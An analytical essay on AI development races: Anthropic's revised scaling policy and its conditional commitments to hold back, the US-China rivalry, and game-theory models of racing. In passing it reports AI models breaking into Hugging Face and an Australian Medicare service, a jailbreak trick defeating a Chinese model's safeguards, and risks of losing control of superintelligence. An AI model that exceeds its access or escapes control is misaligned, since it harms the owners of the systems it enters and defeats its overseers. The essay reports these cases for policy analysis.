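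Anthropic judges all of this itself. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough and what to build or release as a result. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. Outside experts must review a risk report if the Trust asks them to, or if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed too much from the public version for readers to assess its conclusions.

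Anthropic's promise not to cut corners when it leads is the clearest exit condition of the three. It follows from the racing argument, because a developer with a large lead has almost nothing to gain by cutting corners. In the earlier example, a risky step raised Alice's chance of winning by 5 percentage points and added 1 point of risk, so she could justify it if catastrophe was more than 20 points more likely under Bob. If she is so far ahead that the same step raises her chance by only 1 point, she would need a difference of more than 100 points, which is impossible.

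But the commitment to hold back ends as competitors catch up. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and regards any lead of more than three months as significant. If it couldn't show that its model was safe, it would have to hold back for up to three months. After that it could go ahead, even if it had learned nothing reassuring. Anthropic doesn't define a "significant" lead, so it could also shorten the delay by deciding that only a longer lead counts.

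The standards of proof also favour going ahead. Anthropic's duty begins only when it has "clear evidence" of its lead, but ends as soon as it stops believing in that lead. General Groves demanded similarly strong proof before he would rule out a German bomb. Clear evidence about an AI company's unreleased models may be just as hard to get, because competitors don't disclose how far behind they are.

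The commitment for when competitors have strong safety measures doesn't require Anthropic to stop competing. In that respect it is weaker than OpenAI's Charter, which commits OpenAI to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building AGI. It does prevent Anthropic from being the only company that gains an advantage by being careless. Its main weakness is that it applies only if there is evidence that every competitor at the frontier has strong safety measures. If four have excellent safeguards and a fifth does not, the commitment doesn't apply.

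If OpenAI adopted the same rule and the two companies were the only ones at the frontier, two outcomes would be stable, as in the stag hunt that Carlsmith described. If both companies had strong safeguards, each would have to keep them. If neither did, neither would have to develop them, because neither could see strong safeguards at the other. Such a rule can therefore preserve strong safeguards once both companies have them, but it doesn't require either company to develop them first. Appendix A also doesn't commit Anthropic to join a general pause, although Favaro and Clark wrote in a June essay that they expected the company to do so if others verifiably stopped.

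The upleveling commitment is the easiest to trigger, because it applies to models of any ability and requires only one competitor to do better. If Google invented a cheap and reliable way to catch people misusing its models, Anthropic would have to try to match it. Williams and Freund consider the commitment a valuable addition that supports a "race to the top". It is also the only one of the three that never requires Anthropic to delay anything. If a safeguard was very expensive for a competitor or slowed its work greatly, and matching it would burden Anthropic even more, Anthropic could choose whether to adopt it.

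### A close race with careless rivals

None of the three commitments would make Anthropic wait if it were level with or behind a careless competitor. It would have no lead, and it could not say that every competitor had strong safety measures. The upleveling commitment might require some improvements, but no delay.

The racing argument is strongest in this situation, because a small increase in speed may decide a close race, and a careless rival makes it matter more who wins. Anthropic's decision not to bind itself here is therefore consistent with its reasoning. But this is probably also the most dangerous situation, because several companies are hurrying to finish systems that none of them has shown to be safe. It may also be the usual situation. Each of the four labs in the earlier example thought the others were less safe, so each could have concluded that none of these commitments applied.

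Anthropic would still have to keep its existing protections and publish a risk report every three to six months. At the threshold for automated research, it also plans to log all critical development work, use AI to search the logs for threats from employees or AI systems, and test its models systematically for bad intentions. If the overall risk from AI was high and Anthropic justified going ahead by pointing to competitors, it would have to explain how its models and safeguards compared with theirs, what good it did by continuing, and what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when it thinks its own models pose significant risks in absolute terms, though it could still release them.

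Version 3.1, published in April, added that the appendix doesn't prevent Anthropic from refusing to train or release a model in other circumstances. Anthropic also wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the commitments don't cover. It called this a clarification because it had always been free to pause. That seems right, and it means that in a close race Anthropic has stated an intention to consider pausing but still has no duty to pause. Amodei went a little further in November, writing that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, though he gave no test for when it would reach that conclusion.

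### Has any of this applied yet?

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic attributed the decision to the model's large increase in capabilities, and doesn't appear to have invoked its lead over competitors. It also hadn't found that Mythos Preview was highly capable in the policy's sense, which was necessary for the commitment to apply unless such a model was imminent. That autumn, Anthropic still stated in the prospectus for its sale of shares that none of its current models had been designated as exceeding the threshold.

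On 9 November, Anthropic published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The next day, it changed its position. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the prospectus and found that the company now considered the threshold met. It based this on the models it expected to build and on how fast its work was advancing overall, not on anything it had seen its existing models do.

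The judgement was close. In an August risk report, Anthropic had estimated that progress was speeding up by less than a factor of 2. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw a private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. A duty to delay could depend on such a difference, and outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic removed some of its forecasts from what METR could publish.

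The November finding raises the question of whether the lead commitment now applies. Anthropic would have to act on that commitment if it was about to develop a highly capable model and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon do the same. The prospectus doesn't specify which future models it refers to or when they will arrive, and Zinner reports that the company was still "evaluating the implications". Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced whether any of the commitments now applies. It updated its policy page on 2 December, but version 3.4 was still current.

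On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company can evidently hold back without a rule requiring it to, but it can also end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

### The dispute over the broken promise

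Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and defended it the day it came out. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

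One critic replied in the comments on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic's staff had created the impression. The critic recalled more than a dozen occasions on which employees had said the policy bound the company in just this way. They had contrasted it with vaguer assurances that Anthropic would not push forward the state of the art, and had told the critic to hold the company to it. The critic found Karnofsky's own statements consistent over the years. Before the rewrite, Karnofsky had written publicly that voluntary commitments could contain "escape clauses" for a developer whose less careful competitor was close to building a more capable model.

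Another critic said the change broke a meaningful promise that people had based career decisions on. In this critic's view, readers had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the rule that made it pause. Karnofsky replied that anyone should expect a completely new kind of risk policy to change dramatically. He guessed that the complaints about broken promises had some truth to them, but he was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of who had promised what.

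Both sides seem to be partly right. Anyone could read the footnote, and a company that may change its policy whenever its board agrees has not strictly bound itself. But what holds a company to a promise like this is mainly the damage to its reputation if it breaks its word, and that damage is greater if employees and the public believed it would pause. By encouraging people to treat the policy as binding, Anthropic got the benefit of a firmer promise than it had made. Anthropic can revise Appendix A in the same way, so a sceptic has reason to trust the new commitments less than the old ones.

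Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They worried that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought an actual pause would have been a credible warning, which might have persuaded governments to act when a risk report could not. But they had never thought Anthropic was very likely to pause. They saw three choices for the company: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the honest explanation because using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't.

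Anthropic had some other choices, as their own suggestions show. They thought it could have promised minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. Neither would have left it far behind its competitors. It could also have kept a duty to pause for the most extreme risks, with the exception as narrow as it was in 2023.

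They also argued that a company which blames a collective action problem should push harder for the regulation that would solve it. A commenter on Karnofsky's post complained that Anthropic treated the lack of political will as fixed, when Amodei could help build that will by telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable. Amodei has since proposed legislation that includes limits on the speed of AI development, though he still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

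Much of the disagreement is about whether being better than the competition is enough. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, thinks it may not be. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". A racing argument requires only that Anthropic be better than the alternatives by a wide enough margin. The 2023 promise had set a different standard, which was whether Anthropic's models were safe enough, regardless of how they compared with other companies' models.

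## The United States and China

Anthropic justified dropping its promise to pause by pointing to less careful companies. When people make the racing argument about countries, they nearly always fear that China will win. American companies answer to one government, which could in principle slow them all down, but no authority governs both the United States and China. A joint slowdown would therefore depend on each country being able to check what the other was doing.

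### The case for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes this passage as an explicit statement of the assumption behind racing. If he is right, a country without superintelligence could not defend itself against one that had it, and losing to an authoritarian state might be permanent. He also thought a comfortable lead would make the work safer, because the US could use some of it to get alignment right. Someone who worries mainly about an AI disaster could therefore still want the US to pull ahead.

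In late 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration wrote that the US was in a race for global dominance in AI and had to win it. The administration called for lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and exports of American AI to allies. But it treated rapid AI development mainly as a benefit, so it was probably not racing in Saunders's sense, although it used the word.

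Anthropic does think AI development is dangerous, so its case is closer to Saunders's definition. Its policy paper on competition with China, *2028* (2026), gives several reasons for keeping democracies ahead. Repressive governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and enforcement, and AI could do much of that work. AI could also change the military balance within weeks. If a Chinese lab had been the first to build a model as good at finding software flaws as Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure. Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic fears a close race, in which labs would release models with less testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. It thinks the US and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

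On 6 December 2026 Amodei wrote on X that the US industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he called the chance of China joining "very low", but added "but we should try". Yang's *Anthropic CEO: Unless the Whole World Pauses AI Research Together, We Won't Stop Either* (2026) reports that he wanted the pause to be verifiable and thought it even less likely that the pause would last. Six days earlier, Amodei had called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The two statements are compatible if the earlier one was about a pause without China, but the later one is more open to a joint pause.

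He considered a global slowdown more realistic. Democracies would constrain China, and the Chinese government might also restrain its own developers because AI threatens the Party's hold on power. *"The US Alone Must Not Halt AI Development"* (Jeong, 2026) lists the measures he proposed: controls on chip exports, tighter security at AI labs, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. He also wanted talks on limiting military uses of AI, such as biological weapons. He hoped to gain at least a year or two for safety research, though the reports differ on whether he expected this from a pause or the slowdown.

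### Four claims behind the argument

Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates the argument into four claims in an essay on the forum LessWrong:

1. It is possible to build an AI that would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as enough of a lead to achieve complete world domination.
2. Other things being equal, it would be good for the US to get that advantage first.
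3. The US can build such an AI in present circumstances, and soon enough to justify the investment.
4. Trying to build it is the best way for the US to make its values prevail, even if other countries react badly.

Advocates often support the fourth claim by saying that China is already racing, though that statement is not itself on the list. If China would race whatever the US did, US racing would have no effect on rivals. The fourth claim also compares racing with its alternatives, not America's final position with China's. The US could finish ahead of China and still be worse off than if neither had raced.

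Mateusz is especially doubtful about the third claim, because a much stronger side often still can't impose its will on its opponent. The US was far more powerful than its enemies in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and Mateusz counts all three wars as failures. Another example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have driven off every attempt at contact despite having only stone-age technology. That example is weak because no country has had much to gain by subduing them. The wars are better evidence, but Aschenbrenner imagines a far greater advantage than the US had in any of them.

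An AI could also be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but too unreliable to win a war for its owner, in which case the racers would take the risk without gaining the advantage they wanted. The two countries might end up in a new cold war, with proxy conflicts and AI systems near the controls of nuclear weapons. Or the US might gain an advantage that helped it bargain but did not let it dictate terms. Mateusz complains that most advocates of racing don't explain what the US would do with its lead.

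A racer can answer that the US doesn't need to dominate China, only to prevent China from dominating it. Rotblat reasoned this way about the German bomb. This argument is easier to defend, but it justifies less, because keeping roughly level would be enough to avoid defeat unless a lead of a few months is decisive.

Anthropic's position on whether a lead in AI would last is hard to pin down. It warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and expects a continuing contest for advantage. But it also expects AI to help build its own successors, so that an advantage in computing power turns into "a durable lead in AI itself". If the contest has no end, falling behind for a year is bad but recoverable, whereas the case for taking large risks depends on the lead becoming permanent.

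### How much worse would a Chinese victory be?

*2028* discusses the Chinese government's record at length. Critics reply that this record mostly concerns how the government treats its own people. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that "authoritarian" describes a country's internal politics and does not show that it threatens others. It also notes that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from AI-enabled repression. Anthropic points to Chinese hacking of foreign governments and companies, and to exports of surveillance technology that help other autocrats. These harms abroad are real but fall far short of world domination.

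The risk of catastrophe may depend more on the safety of the two countries' labs than on the countries' politics. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. A US government testing centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese labs also often publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can remove the safeguards and the developer can't withdraw the model.

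This is fairly good evidence that Chinese models are easier to misuse, although Anthropic competes with these labs and would gain from restrictions on them. It is much weaker evidence about who would lose control of a superintelligence. Some of the most alarming known loss-of-control incidents happened at an American company. Besides the model that broke into Hugging Face, another OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). American companies may disclose more of these incidents. Either way, nobody has shown that a Chinese victory would be 20 or 40 percentage points more likely to end in catastrophe, the sort of difference Alice needed in the earlier examples.

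### The danger in the racers' own assumptions

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would be decisive, racing to build it is extremely dangerous. They do not dispute that it could be decisive. Katzke is also at Convergence Analysis, so their paper and Mateusz's essay are not fully independent.

The case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, care most about survival and understand the stakes. For the advantage to be decisive, the first state's military power has to jump very quickly, or other states could keep up with projects of their own. The superintelligence also has to defeat nuclear deterrence, because the US could not dominate a country that could still destroy American cities.

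Suppose Chinese leaders learn that the US is a year away from such a system. If they wait, they lose their security for good, so they would have a strong reason to attack data centres or chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. They might gamble that the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. The rival might not realise how important superintelligence is, but that contradicts the assumption that governments understand the stakes. The project might stay secret, but that is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race is close and an American victory is far from certain.

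The US could also lose control of the AI it builds. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they point out that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its owner too. The sudden leap in ability that makes the system militarily decisive also makes it harder to control, and a race gives its developers a reason to finish it before they know how to control it.

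Even a controlled superintelligence could destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect. The people in charge of it would gain enormous power over their own country as well as over China, and a fast, secret project would give the public no say. A country has to avoid all three dangers to win. If, for illustration, it had an independent 80% chance of avoiding each, it would have about a 51% chance of avoiding them all.

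Katzke and Futerman call the result a trust dilemma, which is another name for the stag hunt that Carlsmith described. Each government would prefer that both hold back, but will race if it expects the other to race. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome is for the US.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 4 | 0 |
| US races | 3 | 2 |

If the US thinks there is a 20% chance that China will race, holding back scores 3.2 on average and racing scores 2.8. At 50%, holding back scores 2 and racing scores 2.5. The two options score the same when the chance is one in three. If war and loss of control reduce the score for a two-sided race from 2 to 0.5, that break-even point rises to two in three. The worse a race would be for both countries, the more certain a government should be of its rival's intention to race before joining in.

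Racers have a good reply. If China races alone, Americans still face the danger that a Chinese lab loses control, and they also lose the race. The dangers are therefore reasons for an agreement rather than for the United States to stop alone. Katzke and Futerman do want an agreement, and they think inspectors could enforce one because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the wider economy.

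That is probably the weakest step in their argument. In late 2026, private companies train the most advanced models and sell them to the public for writing code and answering questions, so the dangerous project and the civilian product are largely the same. Training runs are also easy to hide, as Favaro and Clark warned. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies give outside evaluators the access of an employee. This would help greatly if China accepted it, but neither government is likely to open its most sensitive labs to the other's inspectors soon.

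China's leaders do not seem to regard American labs as a mortal threat, so a racer might doubt that China would attack. But if they see no such threat, they probably do not believe that superintelligence is both close and decisive, which makes it less likely that they are racing to build it. They could also change their minds quickly, and the risk of an attack would be greatest just as the American project was about to succeed.

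### Would racing serve American interests?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. An American official could accept their reasoning without trusting China or caring what happens to it. They think advocates of racing underestimate its dangers, including nuclear instability and less effective safety research, and overestimate the prize, because the winner may be unable to dominate the losers completely. They also think advocates neglect alternatives that would provide most of the same benefits with much less risk, namely international cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence.

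The first two points work together. Suppose the US scores its own victory at 100, a Chinese victory at 60 and a catastrophe at zero. Racing raises its chance of winning if there is no catastrophe from 50% to 70%, but also raises the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 20%. Its average score falls from 72 to 70.4. If a Chinese victory meant near-total domination and scored only 20, racing would raise the average from 54 to 60.8. In this example, racing is worth the added risk only if the winner could dominate.

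Their third point is more open to challenge, because an alternative is only useful if the other side will take part. Deterrence would not require much trust, since each country could threaten to sabotage the other's project if it went too far. But Katzke and Futerman fear that such attacks could start a war. A threat of sabotage might keep both countries from racing, or it might turn a misjudged test into a military crisis, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum seem right to add "perhaps".

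### When talk of a race helps to start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge treated talk of a race as dangerous even without an actual race. Such talk can make conflict more likely and encourage developers to neglect safety. They urged researchers to look for descriptions of AI that would promote collaboration instead.

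The table of scores shows how this could happen. An American official who thinks China has a 20% chance of racing should hold back. If speeches about a race persuade the official that the chance is 50%, the US will race. Chinese officials will then see an American project and draw the same conclusion about the US. Each side will be right that the other is racing, but their beliefs will have helped cause the race.

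Some evidence suggests that American claims about China's AI ambitions were overstated. The journalist Garrison Lovely found that the congressional commission cited nothing to support its claim that China was seeking AGI for a decisive advantage. Mateusz looked for such evidence in early 2025 and concluded that the Chinese Communist Party was mostly interested in particular applications of AI, and that AI was one of its many priorities. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, traces the American focus on China to a broader concern in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI, and argues that this focus led to sweeping chip controls in October 2022.

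American rhetoric did not create the rivalry. Anthropic notes that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that it began major chip programmes years before the American export controls. China clearly wants to lead in AI. There is much weaker evidence that it wants to use a superintelligence to dominate the world, but advocates of racing often treat the first aim as proof of the second.

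### How far ahead is the United States?

In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the best American systems were "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, though it said such estimates are necessarily uncertain. It also thought China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad.

Outsiders can compare only the models that companies release. American companies have stronger unreleased models, and Chinese labs have also started to keep their best models private, so the true lead could be larger or smaller than it appears.

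A lead of several months would be too short for what Amodei wants to do with it. If the lead were six months and Chinese labs kept up their present pace, a one-year pause by the US alone would leave it six months behind. This is the best argument against pausing alone, but it assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. Anthropic's own account suggests that it does, since it attributes how close China is to talented researchers, loopholes in the chip controls and "large-scale distillation attacks" on American models. If the US stopped releasing better models, Chinese labs would have nothing better to distil. To that extent, American progress speeds up Chinese progress, and a racer should count this as an effect on rivals.

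### What chip controls do

Anthropic wants to extend the US lead over China mainly by restricting China's access to chips. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. According to one analysis that Anthropic cites, the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, in 2026 and 2% in 2027. By another estimate, tighter controls would give the US about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

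For a racer, these controls have a large advantage over building faster. They lengthen Alice's lead by slowing Bob down, so she doesn't have to take extra risk with her own models. But some observers think the controls push China to develop its own chips or more efficient methods. Anthropic answers that Chinese chipmakers have made little progress on the hardest parts of the manufacturing process, and that discovering better methods also takes a lot of computing power. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but executives at leading Chinese labs also blame the controls for their shortage of chips.

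A longer lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to slow down. In its scaling policy, Anthropic has promised to do this if it gets far enough ahead of its competitors, but the US government has made no such promise. On 26 September, Trump told reporters that the US "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). If he means it, chip controls may give the US a longer lead without making its AI any safer.

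### What Beijing says

President Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for safeguards, including at the White House on 24 September (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026) and in Shenzhen in November. He gave up little by doing so, because calling for human control doesn't commit China to anything specific, and a country that is behind clearly benefits if the country ahead is more cautious.

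Chinese officials and state media reacted badly to the American calls to slow down. Asked about Amodei's September essay, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the state-run newspaper Global Times, accused American executives of using safety to protect their market dominance. It noted that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plans to sell shares, and that the company had signed enormous contracts for computing power. An analyst it quoted thought the front-runners wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for everyone else.

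The newspaper's evidence about motives is circumstantial, and its analysts are unlikely to contradict the official line. But one of its complaints is hard to dismiss, because Amodei wants China to accept limits on its pace while the US keeps denying it chips. In effect, he is asking China to agree to stay behind. A Chinese leader who believed that AI would decide the balance of power would have little reason to accept. Amodei also has reason to fear that if the US lifted its chip controls first, China could catch up and then break the agreement.

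His other hope, that the Party will slow AI down to protect itself, doesn't depend on an agreement. It is plausible, since the Party already restricts what Chinese citizens can read. But a government can keep powerful AI away from the public while still building it for the police and the army.

### After the Trump–Xi summit

In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and created a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described their three-day meeting as producing no major breakthroughs. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials a few days before the summit, and that chip controls stayed out of the talks.

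Trump ruled out closer cooperation almost immediately. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he said on 26 September, and he compared warnings about human extinction to what he called "hoaxes", such as climate change. Three days later he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). He denies that there is any serious harm to outweigh, so he is not making a racing argument in Saunders's sense.

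Bessent sounded more willing, saying in November he expected the dialogue to cover checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions, though China's public summary mentioned neither. As of 17 November, according to EconoTimes, the governments had not announced a date for the next exchange, or said who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what should happen after a warning. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Two days later in Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global regulation while Xi asked for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

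A working channel could still prevent a war. If an AI system escaped from an American lab and broke into Chinese networks, a prompt warning might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the intrusion. But the channel doesn't slow either country down, and it gives neither a way to check whether the other is racing.

Anthropic had argued in May that talks with China would go best while the US had a large lead. Trump believed the US had such a lead, and took it as a reason not to cooperate. Some critics want to move the negotiations to another forum. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a United Nations process for verifying frontier AI and an international body with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems, though such a body could do little without the consent of the US and China.

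Amodei's condition for a pause also requires both governments to take part. He thought China was very unlikely to join, but the American president made the plainest public refusals that autumn. A Chinese developer who wanted to keep going could make Amodei's argument about the United States.

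## What models and experiments show about racing

American and Chinese developers can each say that they would slow down if the other side did. Game theorists and economists have built models to work out when such rivals would stop and what makes them careless. These models can show which assumptions make racing a sensible choice, but they can't establish how dangerous AI is, because the level of danger is itself an assumption. Two experiments published in 2026 tested how people and language models behave in a simple race.

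### Capability, safety and enmity

The founding model is more than a decade old. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Their model has four main quantities:

- **Capability** is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- **Safety** is how many precautions a team chooses to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
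- **The weight of capability** is the maximum itself, μ. If it is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skipping precautions. If it is small, recklessness can decide the race.
- **Enmity**, e, is how bad it is for a team if another team wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e.

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.9 scores 0.3, so it loses to a less capable team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.6. The winner's safety is the probability that its AI works as intended, so this winner's AI would have an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

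The model represents the difference between winners as enmity, *e*. If both teams have safety *s*, a team expects *s* from its own victory and *s* × (1 − *e*) from its rival's, a difference of *s* × *e*. A team with zero enmity doesn't care who wins and has no reason to skimp on safety, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Alice's enmity was 0.5 in the earlier example, where she scored a surviving world at 100 under her own leadership and 50 under Bob's. Armstrong and colleagues don't specify why a team dislikes another's victory, so the model covers profit-seeking firms as well as teams that, like Saunders's Alice, believe a rival would use AI badly.

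A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. It keeps cutting until the two effects balance, where the two sides of the racing inequality are equal. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of μ ÷ (n × e), where n is the number of teams and e is enmity, or complete safety if that figure is above 1. When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%, while five teams each choose 0.2 and the risk is 80%.

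More teams make the race more dangerous. A small cut in safety adds the same amount to a team's chance of winning however many rivals it has, but the cut does harm only if that team wins. A team in a crowded race will probably lose, so it has less reason to be careful. Every team makes the same cut, so none becomes more likely to win. The four labs in the earlier example had the same problem.

### When information makes a race more dangerous

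Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capability. The table shows the risk of disaster, calculated from their formulas, for a race in which μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
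| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about capabilities, including its own, chooses its precautions for an average case. If it learns that it is weak, it knows it can win only by taking risks. If every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut its safety to its lead divided by enmity, the level at which the runner-up gives up trying to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, which means a 70% risk of disaster. The runner-up could overtake only by dropping its safety to zero, and would gain nothing by doing so. With an enmity of 0.5, the same lead allows a safety of 0.6, which means a 40% risk.

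This supports Aschenbrenner's and Anthropic's view that a close race is the most dangerous kind. But the leader in the model uses its whole lead for safety because it has no other use for it, whereas a real company could use its lead to earn more money.

Both patterns have exceptions. When capability matters little and enmity is low, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. When capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk, because the weak teams that gamble are then less likely to win.

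Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims, which would reduce the number of competitors or the enmity between them. They also recommended favouring technical approaches in which a team gains little by taking risks.

### A crowd on thin ice

In the 2013 model, a team can always improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions. Katja Grace questioned whether speed is worth it even for an actor that cares only about itself. In Time in 2023, she compared AI developers to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. They could all reach the shore by stepping carefully. But one of them is tempted to sprint, despite knowing that this could break the ice under everyone, because someone else might sprint first and be less careful.

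Grace gave no payoffs, but some simple ones show how her example could work. Suppose Alice and Bob are the only people on the ice. Whoever reaches the shore first gets 100 and the other gets 60, but both get nothing if the ice breaks. The ice has a 5% chance of breaking if both walk, 40% if one sprints and 70% if both sprint. A sprinter always beats a walker, and if both walk or both sprint, each is equally likely to be first. The table shows what Alice gets on average.

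| | Bob walks | Bob sprints |
|---|---|---|
| Alice walks | 76 | 36 |
| Alice sprints | 60 | 24 |

Alice does better by walking, whatever Bob does, even if she is completely selfish. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, she would always do better by sprinting, and in a stag hunt she would sprint if she expected Bob to.

The result depends heavily on what the loser gets. Suppose coming second is worth nothing, which in the 2013 model means that Alice's enmity rises from 0.4 to 1. If Bob walks, she gets 60 by sprinting and 47.5 by walking. If he sprints, she gets 15 by sprinting and nothing by walking. She should therefore sprint whatever Bob does. With these risks, walking is best whatever Bob does as long as second place is worth more than about 33.

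The result also depends on how much danger a second runner adds. If the ice had a 70% chance of breaking whether one or both of them sprinted, Alice would do better to sprint if Bob did. A developer who says that a reckless rival will cause the disaster anyway is claiming that AI is like this. If each additional careless project creates its own danger, the original table is more realistic.

Grace listed both of these factors, along with how much a slower pace improves safety and how others respond. She also pointed out that the winner of an AI race might be the AI. Three years later, in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) conceded that the people involved say they are racing and certainly go fast, but she still held that going fast is not clearly good, "even selfishly". These claims are consistent because people who overestimate the prize or underestimate the danger will go fast even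 when going slower would serve them better.

### Two firms that can watch each other stop

Alice and Bob choose only once, but companies can watch one another and change course. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange and ask why such an agreement is so hard to achieve.

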